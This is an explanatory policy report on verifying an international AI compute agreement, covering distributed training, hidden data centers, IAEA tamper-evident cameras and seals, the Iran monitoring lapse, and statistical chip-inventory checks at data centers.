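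The connections may not have to be very reliable either. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber. On a small task, each number in an update needed only 5 bits instead of the usual 16, and missing 2 percent of the updates made little difference. By comparison, telecom companies design such links to work 99.999 percent of the time. At 5 bits per number, an update for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 100 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second. That is far too slow for every training step but manageable if the sites exchange updates only occasionally. However, the model in Reddy's main experiment had 22,000 parameters, so a large model may need more precision.

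A much bigger run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10^23 operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies it as the largest real run of this kind. The model matched the quality of Meta's older Llama 2 70B, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about 140 times as many. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at that scale between distant sites with slow connections.

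Rahman used a simulator to estimate the cost of larger runs on sites with far fewer than 5,000 chips each, connected at ordinary broadband speeds. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as at a single site, mainly because copies of a model drift apart when trained separately, and averaging them wastes some of the work. This was the largest loss in most of the simulated runs, and it left between 15 and 90 percent of the computing useful.

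The 30 percent figure was only an example, and it may be too low given the threefold estimate. But the simulated sites had much slower connections than the 2 to 5 gigabits per second used in the test across four American regions, and the simulated cost fell as connections got faster. The 20-site split could therefore cost well under three times as much. Rahman's figures are also uncertain because they rest on experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, which the simulator extends to models up to 300 times as large. Even a threefold cost might not stop a government that badly wanted a secret model.

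More sites give an inspector more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites had a 10 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. At 2 percent each, it would be 33 percent. Finding one site might not end the violation, because newer training methods allow training to continue when a site drops out. The inspector might also be unable to prove that the site was part of a larger operation. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites together instead of one by one.

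Internet traffic is unlikely to reveal that the sites are connected, because nearly all of it is encrypted and Rahman considers the volumes too easy to disguise. Tracking chips is more promising, since scattered training uses chips less efficiently and so needs more of them for the same result. Rahman also suggests that agreements set registration thresholds by memory as well as speed, which would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 operations by roughly 50%.

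Scattered sites also need more staff, each of whom could report the violation. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, and all three apply to hidden data centers and scattered chips. They can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but not against states, which can make it dangerous to speak out.

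### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out when a state is actively concealing them, though they think 100,000 in one place would be difficult to hide. At 1.0 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, such sites would draw 10 to 150 MW, so concealment could raise the size of site that satellites might miss from about 10 MW to as much as 150 MW. Chip production records give only a loose upper bound on how many chips could be hidden, because on the order of a million may be unaccounted for.

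The range is a judgment based on what known sensors can do. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as "under-investigated" and say that its possibilities are very uncertain. Hidden sites could be easier to find than the range suggests, because intelligence agencies may have methods that public research doesn't cover. They could also be harder to find, because the public test behind the 10 MW limit did not measure how well a program would find disguised sites, and no such test appears to have been published. A government could run one on its own territory by altering the appearance of a few real data centers and asking outside analysts to find them.

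## How tamper-evident cameras work and how they have performed in nuclear inspections

Inspectors know where a declared data center is and can put cameras inside it, but it is hard for them to tell whether the pictures are genuine. The host has the strongest motive to falsify them, and the camera stands in the host's building, usually runs on the host's electricity and may go months without a visit from inspectors.

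For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used cameras to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or changed items since inspectors counted them. As long as the record is unbroken, inspectors don't have to recount everything at each visit.

*Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter on nuclear inspection equipment, sets two basic requirements for a tamper-evident camera. It has to work without failing for as long as the inspector is away, for example three months, and any falsified data must be recognizable. The camera doesn't have to survive an attack, because it only has to show evidence of tampering.

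In its 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the IAEA reports that it looked repeatedly for a commercial camera it could use for safeguards and found none that was immediately suitable.

### From the lens to the inspector's screen

The IAEA's current cameras belong to its Next Generation Surveillance System. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes a camera whose sealed core holds the image sensor, the most important electronics and the camera's secret keys. Several physical layers protect the core. Some are passive and show damage if someone breaks in, while others react to the break-in.

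One of the IAEA's electronic seals shows how a reactive layer can work. Fine wires line the whole inside of its housing, and small switches monitor whether the housing is closed. If someone opens the housing, the electronics delete the secret keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years ensures there is always enough power to do this. Without its keys the device can't produce valid data, so an intruder can't hide the tampering by closing the housing again.

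A similar choice arises in proposals to put sealed monitoring devices on AI chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that evidence of tampering is enough for a device that only has to verify what happened. A device that guarantees how a chip will be used in future also has to disable the chip when someone attacks it. Cameras only have to verify what happened, so by this argument evidence of tampering is enough for them.

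Inside the core, the camera signs each picture soon after taking it. The signature is a code that lets the inspector check which camera took the picture and whether anyone has changed it since. The camera also encrypts the picture so that only someone with the right key can view it, which protects the host's commercial secrets if an outsider intercepts the data. Encryption can also keep information from the host, such as a report that a camera's backup battery has failed, which the host could use to choose when to cut the power.

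The camera then stores the picture, even if it also transmits a copy. How quickly the storage fills depends on how often the camera takes pictures. An older IAEA model held up to 150,000 images on a 2-gigabyte card, enough for almost three years at one image every ten minutes but less than two days at one image per second.

Batteries keep the camera running if the building loses power. One older portable model could work for up to 100 days on batteries alone. The central recorder has a separate backup supply, which lasted only about 48 hours in one of the IAEA's older multi-camera systems.

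The camera also records its own condition, including its temperature, battery level, remaining storage and any signs of tampering. At sites with a remote connection, the IAEA collects these records every night. Technicians normally review them daily, though the review can be up to three working days late. If a camera without a connection failed the day after an inspector's visit, the failure could go unnoticed until the next visit.

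Finally, the inspector receives the pictures over the connection or on a storage card collected during a visit. Software checks the signatures, looks for missing or black images, and picks out images in which something has moved. The inspector compares those with what the host has reported. For example, a picture of a crane lifting a container needs an explanation if the host didn't declare the move.

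### How a deleted or altered frame shows up

A signature starts with a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. There is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A *digital signature* is another code, which the camera calculates from the hash and a secret key. The inspector has a matching public key that can check signatures but can't make them. As long as the secret key stays inside the camera, nobody can forge the camera's signature on a picture.

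To protect a series of pictures, the camera can include the hash of the previous frame when it calculates the next one:

hash of frame n = H(image n, time n, number n, hash of frame n − 1)

signature of frame n = sign(secret key, hash of frame n)

H is the function that calculates the hash. Suppose a camera takes a picture of a doorway every five minutes, and the second frame shows someone wheeling out a cart. The hashes in the table are shortened, since real ones are often 64 characters long.

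| Frame | Time | What it shows | Hash of previous frame | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 | Empty doorway | none | 7A3 |
| 2 | 02:05 | Person with a cart | 7A3 | C41 |
| 3 | 02:10 | Empty doorway | C41 | 19F |

If the host edits the cart out of frame 2, the frame's hash changes to, say, E08. The signature was made for C41, so it no longer matches, and the host can't make a new one without the secret key.

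If the host deletes frame 2 instead, frame 3 comes directly after frame 1. But it contains the number 3 and the hash C41, and neither fits a frame that follows frame 1. Changing them would invalidate the signature on frame 3. A copy of frame 1 put in place of frame 2 would have the wrong number and time.

The IAEA's handbook describes combining a signature with a counter or time value, which is enough to catch all of these tricks. Linking the hashes adds protection if someone later steals the secret key. The thief could sign a false frame 2, but its hash would not match the one recorded in frame 3. The thief would then have to replace frame 3 and every frame after it, which would fail if the inspector already had one of them.

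The last frames in a series are harder to protect. If someone destroys the camera and its storage at 02:12, there is no later frame to compare with. The inspector knows that pictures existed and are gone, but can't use the mathematics to recover them. Likewise, the inspector learns that someone interfered with frame 2, but not that it originally showed a cart.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature protects a picture from tampering only after the camera takes it. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (2014) that someone could put a photograph of the empty doorway being monitored in front of the lens. The camera would then take pictures of that photograph and sign them, and the signatures would be valid.

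One remedy is to place each camera in another's view, which makes it hard to approach any of them without being recorded. A second camera also serves as a backup if one fails or something blocks its view, which is why PNNL, an American government laboratory, recommends at least two in parts of uranium enrichment plants.

Another remedy is to change the scene in a way the host can't predict. Baldwin and colleagues built a system that shines colored lights on the scene, so that software could check whether the right spots appear in the right pictures. In a test over about 2 meters, a blue spot on a toolbox was clearly visible in a brightly lit room. The software to recognize the spots did not exist yet, and nobody tried to fake the spots in the test. A wall clock would be a simpler check, but its owner can set it to any time.

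Surprise visits make this kind of deception riskier. A host that has put a photograph in front of a lens has to remove it before an inspector walks in, which is easy before a scheduled visit and much harder without warning.

A genuine picture also doesn't show what happened outside the frame, where someone could use another door or cut a hole in the wall. Inspectors therefore combine cameras with *seals*, devices that show whether anyone has opened a door or container.

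The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal cap that closes a loop of wire. The inside of each cap has random scratches and marks, which the IAEA records before use. An inspector later takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record to check that nobody has replaced the seal with a copy. In 2016 the IAEA was using about 16,000 of these seals a year. A newer type, which inspectors can check on the spot, is gradually replacing them.

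Electronic seals use a loop of optical fiber instead of wire. One type sends a pulse of light around the loop about eight times a second and records the time whenever the loop opens or closes. The host can therefore open a sealed door when it needs to, and the inspector can compare the recorded times with the host's explanation.

A seal on a door won't show that someone has entered through the wall, so the IAEA checks the whole enclosure as well as the seal. For some containers, it uses a laser to map the surface and check whether anyone has cut and rewelded it. It has also installed laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, at five facilities in four countries.

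Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a camera and a seal. Two identical cameras on the same power supply would give less protection, because one power cut or one trick could defeat both.

It also matters who built the camera, because the inspector has to be sure that nobody added a hidden weakness and the host has to be sure that the camera isn't spying on anything else. The IAEA has independent experts look for weaknesses in its seals and monitoring systems. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) says that buying the current cameras also involved independent assessments of suppliers. For an agreement between the United States and China, both sides would probably want to examine the design themselves.

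### The IAEA's camera system in practice

The IAEA had about 1,000 cameras in 2011 and more than 1,400 in 2016. The American Nuclear Society reported in 2021 that the agency had 1,563 cameras and 24,800 seals.

The cameras take still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more. According to Fournier, this saves battery power and makes the record easier to review than film. The IAEA requires the camera to take at least two pictures of any item being moved, so the inspector can tell which way it was going. The longest safe interval is therefore half the time the item would be in view.

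Taking pictures at fixed intervals works well for heavy nuclear material. If a crane needs 30 minutes to move a container across a hall, a picture every ten minutes will show it three times. To record a person who crosses a doorway in four seconds, the camera needs to take a picture at least every two seconds. It can do this, but it then produces 43,200 pictures a day instead of 144. Movement in the scene can trigger the camera instead, but this works only if the software reliably detects the movement.

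Reviewing the pictures takes a lot of work even when the cameras take them at long intervals. If all 1,563 cameras took one picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 225,000 a day. Looking at each for one second would take 62 hours, so nearly eight people would have to spend a full working day on it, every day of the year. According to the IAEA *Bulletin*, the agency regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field. These inspectors also have many other duties.

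*Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, confirms that inspectors devote considerable resources to this review. The IAEA has started using AI to reduce the work. In an August 2025 report to its General Conference, the IAEA said it had authorized deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reported substantial time savings but didn't say how large they were or how often the software missed something important.

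The same report says that the IAEA's digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were more than 99.9 percent reliable. The IAEA calculates this as 1 minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so there was less than one failure per thousand uses. The formula doesn't account for how long a failure lasts, so a one-minute camera outage counts the same as a month-long one. The figure is good evidence that the equipment rarely breaks down, but it doesn't measure how well the equipment detects deliberate tampering.

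Remote transmission lets the IAEA notice a fault sooner and saves inspectors the trip to collect the data. In 2010 the agency received data remotely from 140 of its roughly 400 camera systems. In 2021 it monitored 137 facilities remotely, out of 1,314 facilities and other locations under inspection. Many of those locations may not need cameras, so the low share doesn't mean the rest were poorly monitored. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, an IAEA list of priorities, includes expanding remote monitoring.

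Remote monitoring has been especially useful in Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some nuclear facilities. The IAEA says remote data collection, cameras and other unattended equipment were vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge there.

New cameras take years to introduce. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) dates the current technology to around 2007 and its first use to 2010. The IAEA planned to finish replacing its older cameras by 2020, but in August 2025 it had only "almost completed" the job. By then the new cameras were reaching the age at which Finker and colleagues expected them to need replacing. An AI agreement that had to start quickly would do better to adapt the existing design than to wait for a new one.

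### Iran: cameras that recorded for nobody

Iran is the best-documented case of a host country that stopped cooperating with camera monitoring. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it had accepted more monitoring than its ordinary inspection agreement required, including extra cameras. The IAEA used them to track, among other things, Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal. Iran and the agency reached what the IAEA (2022) later described as a temporary technical understanding. The extra cameras would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would get the recordings and could fill in what it had missed.

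In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran then removed the four IAEA cameras there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*.

Inspectors were not allowed to examine the cameras until September 4. They found one destroyed, one badly damaged and two that looked intact, according to a confidential IAEA document reported by Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage card were missing. The inspectors couldn't determine whether the data from the other three was recoverable.

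By then the IAEA was warning that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "now significantly further declined", as quoted in The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*. From September 20 to 22, Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace the storage cards everywhere except Karaj. Iran said this was because Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation, according to Euronews (2021).

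Iran agreed on December 15 to let the IAEA replace the Karaj cameras, by which time the workshop had been without them for more than five months. Two days later, when asked whether the missing storage unit could have vanished in the attack, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said "We have doubts about that" (AFP, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). An Iranian official insisted that the attack had destroyed it (Press TV, *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack*, 2021). The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, but in either case the inspectors didn't have the unit's footage.

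Seals worked better than cameras in the months that followed, because they stopped production. On January 22, 2022, inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj and then took the cameras down. According to an IAEA (2022) report, the seals stopped the workshop's production of rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts. Another IAEA (2022) report describes how machines at a new workshop in Natanz stayed under seal until the IAEA finished installing cameras on April 12. Inspectors could be confident that a sealed machine was not making parts, but once they removed the seals, they depended on recordings that Iran would not let them see.

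The compromise ended in June 2022. On June 8 the IAEA's governing board criticized Iran, with 30 of its 35 members in favor, and Iran asked the agency to remove the equipment it had installed under the deal. Inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices from June 9 to 11, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Grossi said in an AFP report carried by SpaceWar that about 40 cameras remained in the country.

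The removed cameras went into storage in Iran under IAEA seals. The recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 also stayed there under seal, so inspectors had been unable to review more than 15 months of pictures.

### Why new cameras could not close the gap

In a June 2022 report, the IAEA concluded that because of the missing data it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows since February 23, 2021. At that point it still hoped to check whether Iran's account was consistent with the surviving data.

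By September 2022 the outlook was worse. The IAEA said that if Iran returned to the deal, Iran would have to hand over all its records and accept additional checks. The stored recordings would also have to be complete and accurate. Even then, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming that Iran's declared stocks of centrifuges and heavy water (a material used in some reactors) were consistent with what the agency knew before February 21, 2021.

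For example, suppose a workshop can make up to ten parts a day, and inspectors can't watch it for 470 days, about as long as the Iranian recordings cover. It could have made up to 4,700 parts in that time. If the host declares 3,000 and shows them to the inspectors, they can count them, but they can't rule out that the workshop made another 1,700 and that someone took them elsewhere. Cameras installed on day 471 would record only parts made from then on, so they couldn't show whether the workshop had made those 1,700.

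The uncertainty also doesn't shrink with time. Even working perfectly, the new cameras can't reveal a part that is already hidden, so inspectors would have to find it by other means or obtain trustworthy records from the gap.

Iran's uranium was easier to check during this period because inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants. They could verify the enriched uranium after workers removed it from the machines, without pictures of every step. The amount still inside the machines was only an estimate. The IAEA's most serious loss was the history of objects whose location it did not know.

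In 2023, the IAEA confirmed that it was reinstalling cameras at several Iranian sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*). In June 2025, military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities halted inspections. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month (IAEA report, 2025). On September 9, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, which Grossi described to the board the next day (IAEA statement, 2025).

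Inspections resumed only in part. In late October, Grossi said there was still "some way to go" before monitoring could be fully restored (UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025)). On November 19, in an IAEA (2025) statement, he reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not affected. They still needed access to the affected facilities and to Iran's stocks of enriched uranium.

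The cameras worked as tamper-evident devices in the sense that the IAEA knew which cameras were damaged, which recordings were missing and when monitoring stopped. However, most of the interference was open. Iran announced that it was withholding the recordings and asked the inspectors to take the cameras down. The inspectors would have noticed this with any kind of camera, so the case provides little evidence of how well the sealed housing and signatures would withstand a skilled attempt to falsify pictures in secret.

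The wider nuclear record is encouraging but can't settle that question either. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of nuclear inspections. But cameras are only one part of those inspections, few attempts to cheat them are known, and an undetected attempt would not appear in the record.

Inspectors in Iran lost access to the recordings. Signatures and seals could keep Iran from secretly changing them, but not from withholding them. Iran would have had no control over pictures that had already reached Vienna, which is a strong reason for inspectors to insist on remote transmission from the start. A host worried about commercial secrets might allow the camera to send only the hash of each picture. The inspector could then check later that nobody had changed the stored pictures, but couldn't see them if the host withheld or destroyed them.

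A declared stock of AI chips would be easier to check after a gap in monitoring than Iran's centrifuge parts, if inspectors had recorded each chip's identity beforehand. They could count the chips again and see whether any were missing. The count would not show whether some had been used in another building during the gap, or whether undeclared chips had arrived and left.

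## Confirming that declared chips stay in the building

Inspectors can recount the chips in a declared data center whenever they visit. Between visits, they have to rely on guarded exits and cameras to confirm that nobody has taken chips out. Most of the steps have precedents in nuclear arms control, but nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure at a working AI data center.

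### From declaration to recount

The host first declares the serial number and model of each chip, and the building, rack and server that hold it. In the hypothetical agreement that Baker sketches, data center chips are allowed only at factories, data centers, storage sites and sites that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. Having a chip anywhere else would be a violation, so the inspector would not have to establish what it was being used for.

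Inspectors then pick serial numbers from the list at random, and the host has to show them those chips. An AI chip sits under a heat sink inside a server, so reading a printed number usually means shutting the server down and opening it. The chip can also identify itself electronically. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, notes that existing technology lets a chip prove to outsiders that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product. An electronic check is faster than opening servers, but the proof is only as reliable as the protection of the secret key inside the chip.

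A host that can't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker would address this by requiring each site to keep every chip for a minimum time after it arrives.

Checking numbers from the list can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. To find extra chips, inspectors pick chips in the server rooms and check that they are on the list. They also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Meanwhile, colleagues watch the exits of each room so that nobody can move chips to avoid inspection.

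After the first count, the host moves equipment in and out only through a few entrances, which both sides monitor. Scher and Thiergart think that the fences and cameras data centers already have would probably be enough if inspectors shared control of them, and that this arrangement could be ready in less than two years.

Inspectors also install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart want these to focus on the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers. With four servers to a rack and one camera for every ten racks, it would need more than 300 cameras, a fifth of the number the IAEA had worldwide in 2021. Covering every normal way out would take far fewer cameras, so it makes sense to install the ones at the doors first.

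The host keeps a log of every chip that moves, and inspectors compare it with the footage. A routine repair might look like this:

| Time | Entry in the log | What the cameras should show |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Faulty chip 4471 removed from server 112 | A technician opens server 112 and takes out one chip |
| 09:25 | Spare chip 9083 installed in server 112 | One chip leaves the spares room and goes into the server |
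| 09:40 | Chip 4471 placed in the locked cage | One chip goes into the cage |

If a door camera shows someone carrying a box out and the log has no entry for it, the host has to explain what was in the box.

The last step is to recount the chips with little warning. According to Baker, inspectors can enter declared nuclear facilities on two hours' notice in countries that have accepted the strongest inspection rules, and on 24 hours' notice under the older rules. A host would struggle to bring 1,000 chips back from another site and install them in 125 servers within two hours, especially with cameras recording the work.

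### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If *m* chips are missing from a declared total of *N*, each random check has a chance of *m/N* of picking a missing one. The chance that at least one of *n* checks does so is about

chance of noticing a loss = 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from a site that declared 100,000. Checking 300 of the declared chips at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the same 300 checks give a chance of about 26 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks.

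The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, so a large stock does not by itself require more checks. If 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were missing, a random sample of about 4,650 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Baker made a similar calculation for a hypothetical future stock of 2.5 billion chips and got 58,000 checks a year if a serious violation takes 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it takes 10,000. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories.

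The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers also covers about 300 chips, but it is less likely to reveal a removal, because a host would probably take whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers are gone, inspectors who look for 38 servers have only a 32 percent chance of noticing. To reach 95 percent, they need to look for about 300 different servers, though they can check just one chip in each.

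Repeated visits make small losses easier to detect, provided the chips stay missing. Ten monthly visits with 300 checks each give the same 95 percent chance of detecting that 100 chips are missing as one visit with 3,000 checks, but by then the host may have been using those chips for ten months.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips they see are the ones on the list and that they still work. Otherwise, a host could put a working chip's label on a broken one and take the working chip elsewhere. Checking the chip's identity electronically protects against this, as long as nobody has copied its secret key.

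### Why cameras keep a count valid

A count shows only where the chips were that day. Without cameras, a host could move 10,000 H100s to an undeclared site the next morning and return them before the next scheduled visit, so the next count would show none missing. In 90 days, at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-5.

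With cameras, inspectors can update the first count instead of repeating it:

chips now = chips counted + arrivals since then − departures since then

The host's log lists the chips that arrive and leave, and footage of the exits shows whether the log is complete. If nothing left except what the log lists, the first count, updated from the log, is still accurate months later, and surprise recounts only have to check whether the cameras missed something.

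When a camera fails, the chip count for the area behind it is no longer reliable. Treating each hall as a separate zone, with cameras on its own doors, limits the recount to the affected hall. At a site with ten halls of 10,000 chips each, a failure in one hall would mean recounting 10,000 chips instead of 100,000.

### Repairs

The main difficulty is that chips break. Technicians at a large site open servers every day, and a host could disguise a theft as a repair.

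*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, gives the causes of the 419 interruptions in its 54-day run on 16,384 H100s. Its table attributes 268 of them to the chips, including 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. The accompanying text puts the share at 58.7 percent, which would be 246. The higher number is probably right, because the counts in the table add up to 419 but the percentages add up to only about 95. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have

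268 × (7 / 54) × (100,000 / 16,384) = 212 chip faults a week

Interruptions are only a rough guide to chip replacements. Restarting a server clears some faults, so not every interruption means a new chip. But when a technician replaces a whole eight-chip board because of one fault, eight chips move at once.

More recent figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 chips. At that rate, a job with 100,000 chips, eight per server, would have about 200 interruptions a week. Between 32 and 55 percent of the reported interruptions involved the chips, depending on how one classifies data corruption and faults in devices attached to the server's main board.

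Chips failed much more often in Titan, an older supercomputer. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Titan's 18,688 chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. The model uses a failure rate of about 0.3 per chip per year.

| Source of the rate | Chip faults a week at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 64 to 111 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 212 |
| Titan supercomputer | About 580 |

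The true figure for a new site could be anywhere in this range. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job with 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 560 a week. That is nearly three times what their rate per server implies, and they don't explain the difference. If chips caused the same share of these failures, there would be about 180 to 310 chip faults a week. It therefore seems reasonable to plan for about 200 chip faults a week.

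At 200 a week, technicians would replace more than 10,000 chips a year, a tenth of the site's chips. A host that exaggerated its repairs by 10 percent could remove about 1,000 working chips a year. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice this from the number of repairs alone, because the normal rate is so uncertain.

Inspectors can avoid judging the failure rate by counting a broken chip as a declared chip until someone destroys it. Technicians would put failed chips in a locked cage, and inspectors would check them off at the next visit. If inspectors visited every three months, the cage would hold about 2,600 chips, which would fit in a small storeroom. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction in person, backed by unattended cameras, or that hosts store old chips until they are obsolete. If the manufacturer wants failed chips back for analysis or under warranty, the chips could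 travel in sealed containers to a declared repair center.

A site also needs spare chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on an American supercomputer, projects that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with chip failures. For a site that needs 100,000 working chips, that is 5,000 to 20,000 more. Keeping spares on site means fewer deliveries, but idle chips are the easiest to steal because taking them doesn't interrupt any work. A seal on the spares room would help, though seals are less practical on racks that technicians have to open hundreds of times a week.

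### From missile plants to data centers

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missiles and used *portal monitoring*, which means checking everything that passes through the few permitted entrances of a closed site. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, but a Soviet plant at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar stage. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live near the plant and monitor its exits around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The START treaty of 1991 applied the method to plants that made long-range missiles for mobile launchers.

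The missiles were more than 15 meters long and weighed tens of tons. Inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, and they had an X-ray machine for the larger ones. An H100 weighs a few kilograms at most and fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center could not rule out any departing vehicle, bag or person by size.

But removing a single chip isn't a serious violation the way a single missile was. Smugglers would need 500 trips to take out 1,000 chips two at a time. Even if searches caught only one trip in 100, the chance that all 500 succeeded would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. Airports already screen large numbers of people for much smaller objects, so searches could catch far more than one trip in 100.

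A truck could carry all 1,000 chips in one trip, so inspectors should check every truck and large crate. Random searches may be enough for people on foot.

The calculation assumes that each trip carries a separate risk, but a trick that fools the scanner once may fool it every time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya warns that a state could secretly rehearse its attacks on a copy of the monitoring equipment. Hand searches at random times would make this harder, since a host can't rehearse for a check it doesn't expect.

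Baker found no known major failures in the monitoring of the INF and START treaties, but this record, like that of the IAEA's cameras, is only modest evidence that the method works. Russia later violated the INF Treaty with a new missile, but inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the violation provides little evidence about how well the portals worked.

### The host's fear of espionage

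A host would worry that inspectors and their cameras were there to spy. Even the list of sites is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker notes that states have accepted this risk before. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

A picture of a rack could reveal how the operator has connected the chips, how the cooling works, a password on a screen, or the faces of employees whom a foreign intelligence agency might try to recruit. It can't reveal the weights of the model running on the rack. The camera could also contain a hidden microphone or radio.

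Restricting the view deals with much of this. Door cameras need to show only the door and whatever passes through it. At the racks, a metal plate can block the rest of the room, and the host can check that it works more easily than it could check software that blurs part of the picture. Low-resolution images also help. If each pixel covers 2 cm, a server about 45 cm wide is still 22 pixels across, but text on a screen is unreadable.

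The host may also insist that footage never leave the building. In Cankaya's system, which is mainly for checking what chips compute, confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted. The inspector receives only hashes and can later demand to check a random sample of the records inside the facility. A host that can't produce a matching record fails the check. If cameras worked this way, the host could still withhold footage, as Iran did. One compromise would be to send door footage to the inspector immediately and keep rack footage on site, because door cameras reveal the least about the host's technology and matter most for knowing whether chips have left.

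The two sides could also own the equipment jointly, but both would then have to trust it. Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore avoids shared chips. A glass splitter, simple enough for both sides to examine under a microscope, sends the same signal to two computers, one built by each side. Nothing leaves the facility unless their results agree.

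A camera could feed two recorders, one for the host and one for the inspector. The host would see what the inspector received, and neither side could change its copy without creating a mismatch. The camera itself would still need checking, so inspectors could deliver more cameras than they needed and let the host take apart a random sample before installing the rest.

A mismatch doesn't show who caused it, or whether it was an accident. Cankaya warns that a cheater could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as cheating would quickly destroy an agreement. The remedy is to test the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and to agree on steps for investigating alarms. The host also has to limit how many faults it tolerates, because a malicious device could use deliberate faults to send out information one bit at a time.

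### Two current designs

Aarne proposes making an entire data center verifiable to outsiders. Chips and network devices would prove their identity and settings cryptographically, tamper-evident cameras would be open to third parties, and the system would verify who had access to the building. Aarne expects companies to want some of this anyway, because it would help them show customers and regulators that their security works. That could put the equipment in place before any agreement exists. However, the proposal is a short outline. Aarne says much of the technology exists but lacks the precise standards governments need to require it or write it into an agreement.

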